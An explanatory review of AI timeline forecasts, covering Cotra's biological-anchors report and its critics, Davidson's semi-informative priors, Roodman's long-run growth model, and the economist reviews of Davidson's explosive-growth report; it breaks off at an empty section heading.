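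In the dialogue, Yudkowsky left Open Philanthropy's answer to this point blank and said that he could not predict it. Cotra's report does contain part of an answer. She separated steady improvements from "breakthrough" progress, which takes a task from impossible to feasible, and based her halving rate on measurements of the steady kind. On that reading, the halving rate should not be expected to reproduce the jump from 2006 to deep learning. But this defence works only if the breakthroughs that transformative AI needs had already happened by 2020, which Yudkowsky doubted. Karnofsky had some evidence against that doubt, since deep learning had produced most of the advances in AI for nearly a decade, and he thought it odd to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had arrived.

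He also suggested a fix for the model, though he did not believe in it. It assumes that the computation needed to build a mind lies somewhere between what evolution used, which an earlier forecaster had put at about 10⁴³ operations, and what a single brain uses. Researchers who knew nothing about how to build a mind would have had to repeat evolution. Gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps that reduce a model's errors, had already cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should cut it further. A forecaster who accepted this would put more weight on those of Cotra's anchors that require less computation and get an earlier date.

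### The suspicion about thirty years

Yudkowsky's most quoted jibe was that Cotra's 2020 forecast of roughly 2050 fit "Platt's law", the science-fiction writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky suggested that inputs such as the halving rate were loose enough for a forecaster to settle on a respectable-sounding number without noticing.

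Karnofsky said the report had left him with a median of about 40 years, while people he knew had used it to reach 15 years or less, so it did not force its readers to conclude 30 years. A reader who fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts found that it followed Platt's rule badly, though the match improved without the forecasts beyond 2100. Karnofsky also thought that Moravec's 1988 guess, about a technology with no roadmap, had been rather good compared with most people's assumption that no such technology was coming.

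A critic later made the more serious version of the charge, noting that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timeline through about five changes of view, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. She herself attributed most of the shift to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The model could therefore have given other answers, and public opinion about AI was moving in the same direction as hers. Alexander was less suspicious. He noted that hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress by 2020, so she had little to choose from for the most important input. The evidence does not settle her motive, but her revised median of 2040 was 18 years away when she wrote, which is some evidence against a habit of always forecasting thirty years ahead.

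### Moore's law

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would keep falling for about fifty years, an extension of Moore's law, the long-running trend by which chipmakers fit ever more transistors on a chip. Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended mostly on this assumption. If computation becomes cheap enough, developers can eventually afford any requirement, even a rerun of evolution, and the estimates of what brains and genomes need hardly matter. When he varied the assumption, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with the full improvement, 52% with an improvement of just under a thousandfold, and 34% with no improvement in computers at all.

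The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, illustrates his point. If chips never got cheaper than they were in 2020, 1% of the largest economy's output in 2100, a little over $2 trillion, would buy about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of what the anchor requires, even after algorithms have improved as much as Cotra allowed. The anchor therefore gives a date only if chips get cheaper.

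A defender who disclosed that Cotra was his wife replied, first, that the model was less sensitive to the price of computation than it looked. It spreads its probability across about twenty orders of magnitude, so each tenfold drop in price adds about six percentage points, and going from 34% to 78% takes around seven such drops. Another critic had read the step from 34% to 52% as the effect of a sixfold improvement, which would be bizarre, and corrected the error when told of it. Second, the defender argued that chip prices were better understood than most of the other inputs, because physics limits how cheap computation can get and ordinary extrapolation gives a minimum for how far the price will fall. He thought uncertainty about the training requirement mattered far more, especially for the next 20 years.

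Alexander said he had never fully understood the objection, because every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. But a meteor is very unlikely, while engineers had good reasons to expect chip improvement to slow at some point within fifty years. The better reply is that the forecast for the 2030s and 2040s does not depend on chips improving for all fifty years.

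A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* raised a more specialised reason to doubt the trend. This was Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The world economy takes about 25 years to double. In 2020, when world output was around $85 trillion, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened a factory that cost $17 billion. If both trends continue, one factory would cost 1% of the world's annual output in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080. Part of the past fall in chip prices may therefore have come from spending a growing share of the economy on making chips, which cannot go on forever. A forecaster who accepted this would expect the price of computation to stop falling earlier than Cotra did, and would forecast later dates than hers.

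### Single values where there should be ranges

Hobbhahn's first complaint was that Cotra accounted for uncertainty in some inputs but not others. She gave the training requirement a wide distribution but used single values for how fast computation gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. He thought this made the forecast overconfident, and that it should have given more probability to much earlier and much later dates.

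Reasonable disagreement about the rate of algorithmic progress can move the forecast by nearly a decade, and a model that fixes this input shows none of that spread. Under Cotra's central settings, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2044. By a rough calculation, the date is about 2039 if the compute requirement halves every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured, and can fall by five orders of magnitude, the largest reduction she allowed for any anchor. If the requirement halves every three and a half years, the slowest rate she used, the date is about 2048. Alexander thought that a formal analysis with distributions on these inputs would have identified algorithmic progress as one of the places where the forecast could go badly wrong. Cotra had let readers change the values themselves and had told them which ones she trusted least, but few of those who quoted the median made use of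 this.

Hobbhahn's second objection was that he believed algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed, which meant earlier dates. He had two more years of evidence than she did. Researchers had measured the rate of improvement on one image-recognition benchmark, and without more data it seems plausible to adjust that rate in either direction. Cotra slowed it down. The argument for speeding it up is that AlexNet's level of accuracy was an easy target by 2019, with most of the savings already found, and that there is more to gain on harder tasks at the frontier.

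### Averaging anchors that contradict each other

Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, before Cotra released the report to the public, and her folder of public reviews now includes what he wrote. His main concern was the way she combined the anchors. She took a weighted average of their distributions:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

Here x is the computation needed, each p is one anchor's distribution and each w is its weight. Roodman called this approach "ecumenical" and thought it wasted information. All the anchors are trying to measure the same thing, and when a statistician has several uncertain measurements of one quantity, the standard Bayesian method is to multiply them and rescale:

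p(x) ∝ p₁(x) × p₂(x) × …

Averaging the anchors' distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose one anchor centres on 10³¹ FLOP and another on 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of one and a half orders of magnitude. Averaging them gives two separate humps. Multiplying them gives a single narrow hump around 3 × 10³⁴, a value that is unlikely under both anchors. Roodman acknowledged that this looks strange. He offered the formula to make readers ask how the frameworks could be reconciled, and did not want Cotra to apply it mechanically.

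Other readers of the review objected that the rule requires measurements of one quantity, whereas the anchors are rival accounts of how the first transformative model will come about. Its training might need a horizon of a few seconds or of several months, but not both, so multiplying the probabilities for the two cases would be meaningless. The objection seems right, because uncertainty about which horizon is needed is not evidence for one in between.

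Roodman's constructive proposal, a single model with two levels of training, was better than the formula. At the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers try out designs, as evolution tries out genomes, and each trial requires a complete run of the lower level. The model would have combined the lifetime and evolution anchors and included the cost of experiments, which Cotra's formula does not represent separately. Its effect on the forecast date is unclear, because that depends on how many trials researchers need. Roodman's multiplication rule would have narrowed the forecast, leaving less probability on both very early and very late dates, the reverse of what Hobbhahn wanted.

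### Kidneys, solar panels and the year 2020

In 2026, after Alexander had published his retrospective on the report, Schneider-Joseph left a comment criticizing Cotra's estimate that the machine-learning systems of 2020 were about two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. The estimate had received little attention until then. Alexander reprinted the comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. One of the comparisons behind the estimate was between a dialysis machine, which averages about 170 watts over a week for a typical patient, and a kidney, which uses perhaps half a watt. Others concerned solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of the V100, a graphics chip.

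Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have almost nothing to do with machine learning in 2020. The ratios for dialysis machines and solar panels would have been much the same in 2000 and will probably be much the same in 2040. So the estimate describes human engineering in general, but the model uses it as a measure of the state of algorithms in a particular year.

Cotra's compute requirement begins to fall in 2020, but the comparisons behind it give no reason to prefer one starting year to another. An analyst who used the same comparisons in 2000 would have started the same requirement falling 20 years earlier. The medium-horizon anchor's requirement halves every two years, so it would have dropped a thousandfold by 2020. If Cotra had started a thousand times lower and allowed the same further progress, that anchor's date would have moved from 2044 to about 2035. An analyst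 who applied the same comparisons to 2040 would get a date in the 2050s. The objection therefore makes the date less certain without showing which way it should move. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had just missed this.

Surprisingly, the critics had missed this weakness, though seeing it takes no knowledge of neural networks. A reader only had to ask what the figure would have been in another year. Yudkowsky had rejected biological comparisons altogether and so had no reason to examine this one, and most of the others had argued about trends.

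### Which objections needed a specialist

| Objection | Critic | What it took to see it | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains and machines use computation too differently to compare | Yudkowsky | General reasoning about analogies | None by itself |
| New methods break a smooth halving rate | Yudkowsky | Knowing how AI worked before deep learning | Earlier |
| The result depends on chips getting cheaper for decades | Nostalgebraist | Changing one input at a time | Later |
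| Chip factories grow in cost faster than the economy | A LessWrong commenter | Knowledge of the chip industry | Later |
| Key rates are single values | Hobbhahn | Ordinary modelling practice | Wider range |
| Algorithms improve faster than assumed | Hobbhahn | Familiarity with machine-learning research | Earlier |
| The anchors should be reconciled | Roodman | Statistics | Narrower range |
| The gap with the brain has no date attached | Schneider-Joseph | Asking what the comparisons measure | Either way |

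Any careful modeller could have raised five of the eight objections, and Cotra's report made them easier to find. Nostalgebraist found the thinly supported part of the forecast without studying algorithms, because Cotra had pointed it out herself, and he quoted her. He complained that she had put her effort in the wrong place, but he could only conclude that readers should trust the numbers less. Hobbhahn's claim that the true rate of algorithmic progress was faster required some knowledge of the field and newer results.

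It is less clear that a specialist would have corrected this in 2020. Cotra relied on Christiano's summary of the older study, and Christiano thought the study's results pointed to a rate similar to Hernandez and Brown's or slightly slower.

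## Forecasts drawn from historical records

Cotra's model needed technical inputs such as the horizon length, and the experts she consulted disagreed about them. Two of her colleagues tried to forecast without such inputs. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability of AGI a person should hold if they had been isolated since 1956, the year the field of AI began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computation went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used data that contained almost nothing about AI, fitting a growth model to the output of the world economy since 10,000 BCE.

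### Years of research as failed trials

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson wanted one for AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, the rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

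Tom Davidson rejected the forecast from Laplace's rule because, applied to the 1950s, the rule gives an absurd 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The rule assumes complete ignorance, but anyone in 1956 knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Davidson let the forecaster choose the starting point. If the first trial has probability p of success and n trials have then failed, the next one succeeds with probability

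1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p, the chance of success in the first year, is one half. Davidson's central choice was p = 1/300, which gives even odds of AGI within 299 years of 1956. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364, so the chance of failure is 363/364. The chance of failure rises to 364/365 for 2022, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036. Multiplying these sixteen fractions cancels everything except 363/379, or 95.8%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. The same calculation to 2100 gives 18%.

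When the starting probability is low, as in this example, the failures matter little. Sixty-four years without success reduced the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Under this rule, a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 5% therefore cannot justify that figure by decades of failure alone, and must have expected from the outset that AGI would take centuries. The failures do limit optimistic forecasts, because with yearly trials from 1956, no starting probability can raise the chance by 2036 above 20%.

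Davidson's full rule also has a setting for how strongly each failure counts, which he chose by judging which updates looked sensible. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, one extreme setting cuts it to 1/600 after 50 failures and another only to 1/105, and he thought both unreasonable. Within the range he preferred, the choice of setting changed the 2036 figure by less than one percentage point when the starting chance was 1/300.

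### How the choices move the answer

The starting probability matters most, and Davidson took it from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way. He considered technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build the most relevant. He listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would make p about 1/76 and the probability by 2036 about 10%. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he adjusted for this and proposed 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He used three other classes:

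- Technologies that transform work and society are rare. Assuming that history contains two, he put p below 1/130.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. Since he expected fewer than one to arrive in a decade, p had to be below about 1/100.
- Notable mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This was his best data and, he thought, the least like AGI.

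He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The table shows how changing one choice affects the worked case.

| Choice | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Worked case: p = 1/300, start in 1956, one trial a year | 4% |
| p = 1/50 | 12% |
| p = 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| Start in 2000, when a brain's worth of computing power became affordable | 5% |
| Start in 5000 BCE, with every year counting equally | 0.2% |
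| Start in 5000 BCE, with years weighted by technological progress | 3% |
| A trial is a 1% rise in the total years of work by AI researchers | 8% |
| A trial is a 1% rise in the computation of the largest training run | 15% |

The start date makes little difference unless one assumes that people have been trying to automate their work since farming began. Even then, most of the effect disappears if ancient years count for less than modern ones.

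What counts as a trial makes a bigger difference because the inputs to AI research were growing quickly. Davidson estimated that researcher effort in AI grew by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a typical field. Computation was growing faster still. The 15% in the last row also gives half its weight to a recent start date and uses Cotra's anchors for the computation done in a human lifetime and in evolution. That forecast therefore depends on claims about how AI works, and Davidson admitted that this part departed from the spirit of the report.

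He then averaged the versions, with 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, and cut the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates were 1% and 5%, and his high estimates were 18% and 35%. The central estimate for 2036 is double that of the worked case, but the one for 2100 is nearly the same, partly because he assumed that growth in researchers would slow after 2036 and that spending on training runs would stop rising.

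### The reviews of the priors report

Open Philanthropy published three academic reviews, one by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and one by the economist Robin Hanson. Halpern, who studies reasoning about uncertainty, objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half, but we know far more about the first. Davidson's rule does treat the two differently, since a forecaster who is unsure of the bias will change her estimate faster after a run of tails. But the final probability does not show this difference, and averaging many versions of the rule only produces another single number.

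Hájek and Strasser read a draft with a final probability of 7.3% and thought the decimal place made a vague judgement look precise. In the published report, Davidson wrote that nothing beyond one significant figure was meaningful. Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them, so that the reader has to search for them. Davidson's published summary lists the four main inputs, but mentions the forecast of spending on computation only in a footnote.

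One reader later counted all three reviews as strongly negative. Another replied that complaints about precision do not show whether the estimate is too high or too low, and that Halpern had also called the report the most serious attempt of its kind he had come across. The second reader is right about the complaints, but they still matter to a funder, because the two ends of the range, 1% and 18%, would justify quite different budgets.

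A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, called the framework useless because there is no clear-cut first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson had largely answered this objection. A forecaster can instead estimate the chance of AGI within, say, 100 years of effort, which determines the first-trial probability whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also tried models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. They gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple rule's, because they assume nothing about how many steps remain. Estimating the chance of AGI within 100 years remains just as difficult.

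### Twelve thousand years of growth

Roodman's data begin with an economy of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. An economy growing exponentially doubles at fixed intervals. The world economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown larger, which Roodman described with an equation of roughly this form:

g = s × yᴮ

Here y is gross world product, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half, and the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about three times the length of the first. On the fitted curve, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and becomes infinite in 2047.

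In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had already fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman's main addition was randomness, which he modeled by adapting mathematics that economists use to price financial options. In these models, a quantity follows a trend but is subject to random shocks whose effects carry forward. This suited a historical record that includes plagues and wars, and whose data points are 5,000 years apart at the start and nine years apart at the end. He then used the fitted model to simulate history thousands of times. One simulated economy took off by 3000 BCE, and others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

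Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to his model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Instead, starting from 2019, the model put the probability that output never becomes infinite at 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date for it becoming infinite at 2047, give or take 16 years. These figures allow for random shocks and for errors in fitting the model, but they assume that the equation has the right form, so the 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure means very little.

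Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating forward to 1820. Real output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier data. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long pattern implies. By a rough calculation, the fitted curve implies that the world economy should have grown about 6% in 2019, twice the actual rate.

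### How Roodman read the infinity

Roodman took his model's projection of an infinite economy in 2047 as a sign that the model had left the range in which it is accurate, because something it ignored had become important. For example, his equations let new technology spread instantly, but in reality it takes time, and a delay of any length rules out infinity. Output could still become enormous, and he thought AI was the most plausible route.

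Roodman also asked whether the curve had any basis in economics. Standard growth models produce steady growth partly because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Roodman let economies invest in technology as they invest in factories. In his simplest example, all inputs including technology double in one generation, so output quadruples. The larger output allows more investment, so all inputs triple in the next generation and output rises ninefold. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the boom turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that the range of possible futures is wide.

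His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which he updated in 2026, presents the model as a test of the ordinary forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The model is better suited to this more modest use than to predicting a date. The test gives even someone who doesn't believe the curve a reason to doubt a confident forecast of slow growth.

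### Garfinkel's objection

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who wrote on the risks of AI, argued that the ancient data are too poor to show smooth acceleration in the early part of the curve. Until about 1800, estimates of output are mostly estimates of population. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, historians whose population figures many scholars use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman's first figure multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 a year, a guess at bare subsistence.

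Guesses like these can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or was fairly steady between a few sudden jumps, such as the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. A smooth acceleration would give a rough date for the next explosion, whereas two or three past jumps would show only that another is possible. A master's student who had worked with Garfinkel used population estimates from radiocarbon dating and found long stagnation between a few jumps, including thousands of years of it in China, but warned that much of the work was rushed.

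In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had rejected the wrong claim. Garfinkel had tested whether B equals 1, as the economist Michael Kremer found for population in 1993, but any B above zero still takes the curve to infinity. Roodman was right about the algebra, but his own value of 0.55 for B comes from the same kind of ancient estimates, and his test had already shown the industrial revolution to be a break in the curve. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, called the fit with accelerating growth "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

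Another objection concerns the recent part of the curve, where growth stopped accelerating. A comment on the EA Forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that Kremer's model also fitted the past well, until richer people stopped having more children. Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if new ideas become harder to find, growth speeds up only while extra output produces extra people to look for them. Once extra output stopped producing extra people, such models would predict the steady growth seen since about 1880. On this account, the old curve resumes only if something replaces the missing people, and the case for explosive growth from AI depends on machines doing so.

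### Evidence outside both methods

Davidson and Roodman both used statistics well. Davidson found a serious fault in a rule that people had been applying informally to AGI, and showed which input the answer depends on. Roodman built a model that included a measure of its own error, which earlier curve-fitters had not done. But both also needed facts that statistical skill could not supply. Davidson needed to know how often ambitious research succeeds, and Roodman needed ancient population figures. Garfinkel based his objection on reading about premodern economies.

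Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how quickly it was improving, which he noted some people consider the most important evidence. He pointed out that this made his near-term probabilities too high in 2021, because AI systems were then nowhere near AGI. He suggested that anyone who felt sure AGI would not arrive by 2025 should count those years as failures too, which cuts his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI in his sense had not arrived by the end of 2025, so his method, which ignores the progress AI made in those years, now gives the lower figure unless the inputs have grown faster than he assumed.

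Davidson wanted someone to test the method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking how accurate its probabilities would have been. He had not done this, so the report has no evidence that events the method gives an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time.

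## The explosive-growth report and its economist reviewers

For economic growth to accelerate as it once did, something has to make up for richer societies having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether AI could do this and how fast the world economy would then grow. He defined explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the recent rate.

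Davidson worked from economists' existing models of long-run growth. Open Philanthropy sent drafts to several economists and published their comments and, in some cases, the letters that followed.

### How ideas once sped up growth

Davidson started from two records of economic growth. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will keep growing at about that rate. But growth in world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years, which suggests that it could speed up again. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from there to 3%.

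Some growth economists use ideas to explain why growth sped up. They build on Paul Romer's 1990 point that only one factory can use a given machine, while any number can use the same design. Doubling workers and machines doubles output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. For most of history, extra output also increased the population. Better farming fed more children, some of whom grew up to have new ideas, and each round of growth came a little sooner than the last. This cycle broke after about 1880, when parents in richer countries began to have fewer children and new ideas raised incomes instead of population.

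Ancient output figures are too poor to test this account, so Davidson also used Kremer's comparison of five regions that developed in isolation. The more people a region had in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, a perfect ranking that chance would produce about once in 120 tries. But five cases leave room for other causes, and Davidson noted that Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution. Davidson thought both accounts were partly right.

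### A small growth model

What AI would do to growth depends on which inputs an economy can buy more of. In a simple model, output Y is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Technology improves according to

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

R is spending on research, which takes a fixed share of output, and c is a constant. Dividing by A^φ reflects the assumption that each further improvement is harder to find. This is close to the model that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, used in their review of the arguments, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They put the ratio λ/φ at about 0.32, an estimate for the American economy. At that value, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter.

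An economy can spend its output on machines and research, but today it cannot buy more people. Doubling both machines and research therefore multiplies output by 2^(0.3 + 0.32), or 1.54. If AI could do any job that a person can, a firm short of labour would buy more computers, so spending could increase L too. Doubling all three would then multiply output by 2^(0.3 + 0.7 + 0.32), or 2.5.

| Labour | Output after doubling everything that output can buy | Growth in the long run |
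|---|---|---|
| Workforce stays constant | 1.54 times | Fades towards zero |
| Workforce grows 1% a year | 1.54 times | Steady at about 1.8% a year |
| Output can buy AI workers | 2.5 times | Speeds up with each doubling |

If doubling the inputs raises output by only 54%, there is proportionately less to reinvest each time, and growth lasts only as long as the population keeps growing. If output instead rises to 2.5 times its previous level, there is proportionately more to reinvest, and each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes eight. The seventh begins after about 37 years and takes 2.6 years, with output by then growing by more than 30% a year. Like Roodman's curve, the model predicts infinite output soon afterwards, so it should not be trusted that far.

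In these equations, growth accelerates once the exponents on the inputs that output can buy add up to more than 1. This happens when machines take over a little more than half of labour's contribution, so AI would not have to replace everyone. The threshold is this low because the first equation lets plentiful machines make up for scarce people without limit. Much of the argument between Davidson and his reviewers was about that assumption.

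### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson found the same behaviour in a wide range of published growth models, including ones designed to explain the steady growth since 1900, once he let machines replace workers in them. He estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century by multiplying a probability above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability above one third that growth then explodes.

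These figures are floors. Coefficient Giving's edition of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives his central estimate as about 30%, and Davidson's shorter summary gives about 25%. (Erdil and Besiroglu later quoted the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but in the report it already includes the chance that such AI never arrives.)

He gave a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of about 40%, to the opposite outcome, in which growth slows until the world economy doubles about every 50 years. The constant-workforce case in the table is an extreme version of this slowdown. Rich countries have kept growth steady by increasing their number of researchers exponentially, and population forecasts suggest they cannot continue. His two central estimates leave a probability of only about a third for everything in between, including the outcome most economists would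 forecast.

In a survey about growth to 2100, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson objected that the survey showed the experts only twentieth-century data and did not ask about explosive growth or mention AI. He also pointed out that they rated their own expertise on the question at only about 6 out of 10. These are fair complaints, but they do not apply to the economists who read his report, and they mostly stayed doubtful.

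### Benjamin Jones and the tasks that stay hard

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied why innovation gets harder as knowledge accumulates. He, Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones had written one of the papers on AI and growth that Davidson studied most closely. Benjamin Jones admired the report's clarity and thought 30% growth very unlikely, though he declined to give a probability.

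Jones first criticized Davidson's argument that growth might rise tenfold again, as it had when it went from 0.3% to 3%. He said the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. The data establish that growth rose by about three percentage points, and nobody has seen it rise by 30 points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less, but replied that an economist who reasoned this way in 1600 would have wrongly ruled out 3% growth. His example shows that past growth is a poor guide to the maximum, but it gives no reason to expect 30% in particular.

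Jones's main objection concerned bottlenecks, the tasks that stay hard while others get easy. As some goods become cheap, spending moves to goods that nobody has learned to make cheaply, and those goods come to determine how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming has nevertheless fallen from about half of American output to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Under Moore's law, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, yet US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

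A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI makes a share s of the economy's tasks free and unlimited, while everything else stays as it was. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily plentiful things can replace scarce ones. When σ is below 1, the scarce tasks cap total output, however good AI gets at the others.

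Jones reported a calculation in which AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks and income rose by only 50%. Davidson redid the calculation with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of two thirds, which he took to be the standard value, and income rose fourfold. Jones's result corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Their published exchange did not settle which value is right, and the gap between the results grows as AI does more tasks. If AI did 90% of tasks, Davidson's value would allow a hundredfold gain, while a σ of 0.37 would allow slightly less than a fourfold gain. An economy growing at 30% a year would use up a fourfold gain in a little over five years, and a 50% gain in less than two.

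Davidson answered that a lot of growth could happen before the cap was reached. AI advisers could supply expert medical, legal and business help in any quantity, and AI workers could then research things people would pay a great deal for, such as much longer lives. He also suggested that AI might raise everyone to the living standard of today's rich. Jones replied that this was a different argument. Many poor countries already fail to use existing technology, for reasons such as corruption and insecure property rights, and Davidson had not said how AI would fix those problems.

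The bottlenecks Jones described were often physical. More self-driving cars would not make a journey shorter and might make traffic worse. An AI with a new theory of physics might need a larger particle collider to test it, and building one would take years. He also expected airline pilots, doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist machines that made their skills worthless. Davidson agreed that politics could delay growth but doubted that the delay would be permanent, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others until they copied it.

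By the end, Davidson and Jones had moved closer together. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts, and Jones said that a burst of perhaps a decade seemed more plausible to him than a sustained one. Jones later acknowledged, in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, that robots that matched people physically and mentally could produce "really rapid growth and higher standards of living".

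### What people would want

Another growth economist put the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero, even after accepting Davidson's scenario for the sake of argument and supposing that AI could replace people in every task. The reviewer gave a roughly 20% chance of explosive growth in productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. The estimates differ because people might use the gain to work less. If wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 would be about four times richer by 35 and might retire or work 15 hours a week. Output might then hardly rise, even though everyone was far better off.

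This reviewer also thought that people would want only so much of whatever AI made cheap. Someone who can afford a dozen refrigerators buys one and spends the rest of the money on a holiday or surgery. As spending moves to goods whose production improves slowly, the whole economy's productivity growth falls towards the slowest rate among those goods.

The reviewer's near-zero probability rested on the claim that human wants are limited, which the reviewer began to qualify in response to Davidson. Davidson pointed out that average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so most people are far from having enough. The reviewer called this a good counterargument, but noted that 30% growth would soon satisfy those wants too. Davidson then asked about robots that build more robots to do medical research, and the reviewer agreed that the demand for health might have no limit.

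The same reviewer thought the report made acceleration look like the normal expectation. A baby who triples in weight in her first year would weigh 2.7 billion pounds by 18 if she kept tripling every year, but biology predicts her future weight better than extrapolating the curve does. Davidson said he had meant to present the two records side by side with neither as the default, and he edited the abstract.

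A third economist, who works on steering new technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, largely agreed with Davidson. This reviewer spent about seven hours on the draft and concluded that a few decades of explosive growth were conceivable. The reviewer's doubt was again about satiation, the point at which people can consume no more. The reviewer assumed that nobody could consume more than $4 billion a year, a rough figure for the growth in Bill Gates's fortune, and calculated that the average person would reach that level in about 46 years at 30% growth and in over 600 years at 2%. Davidson replied that better technology might keep raising consumption without using more resources.

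### Growth on which island?

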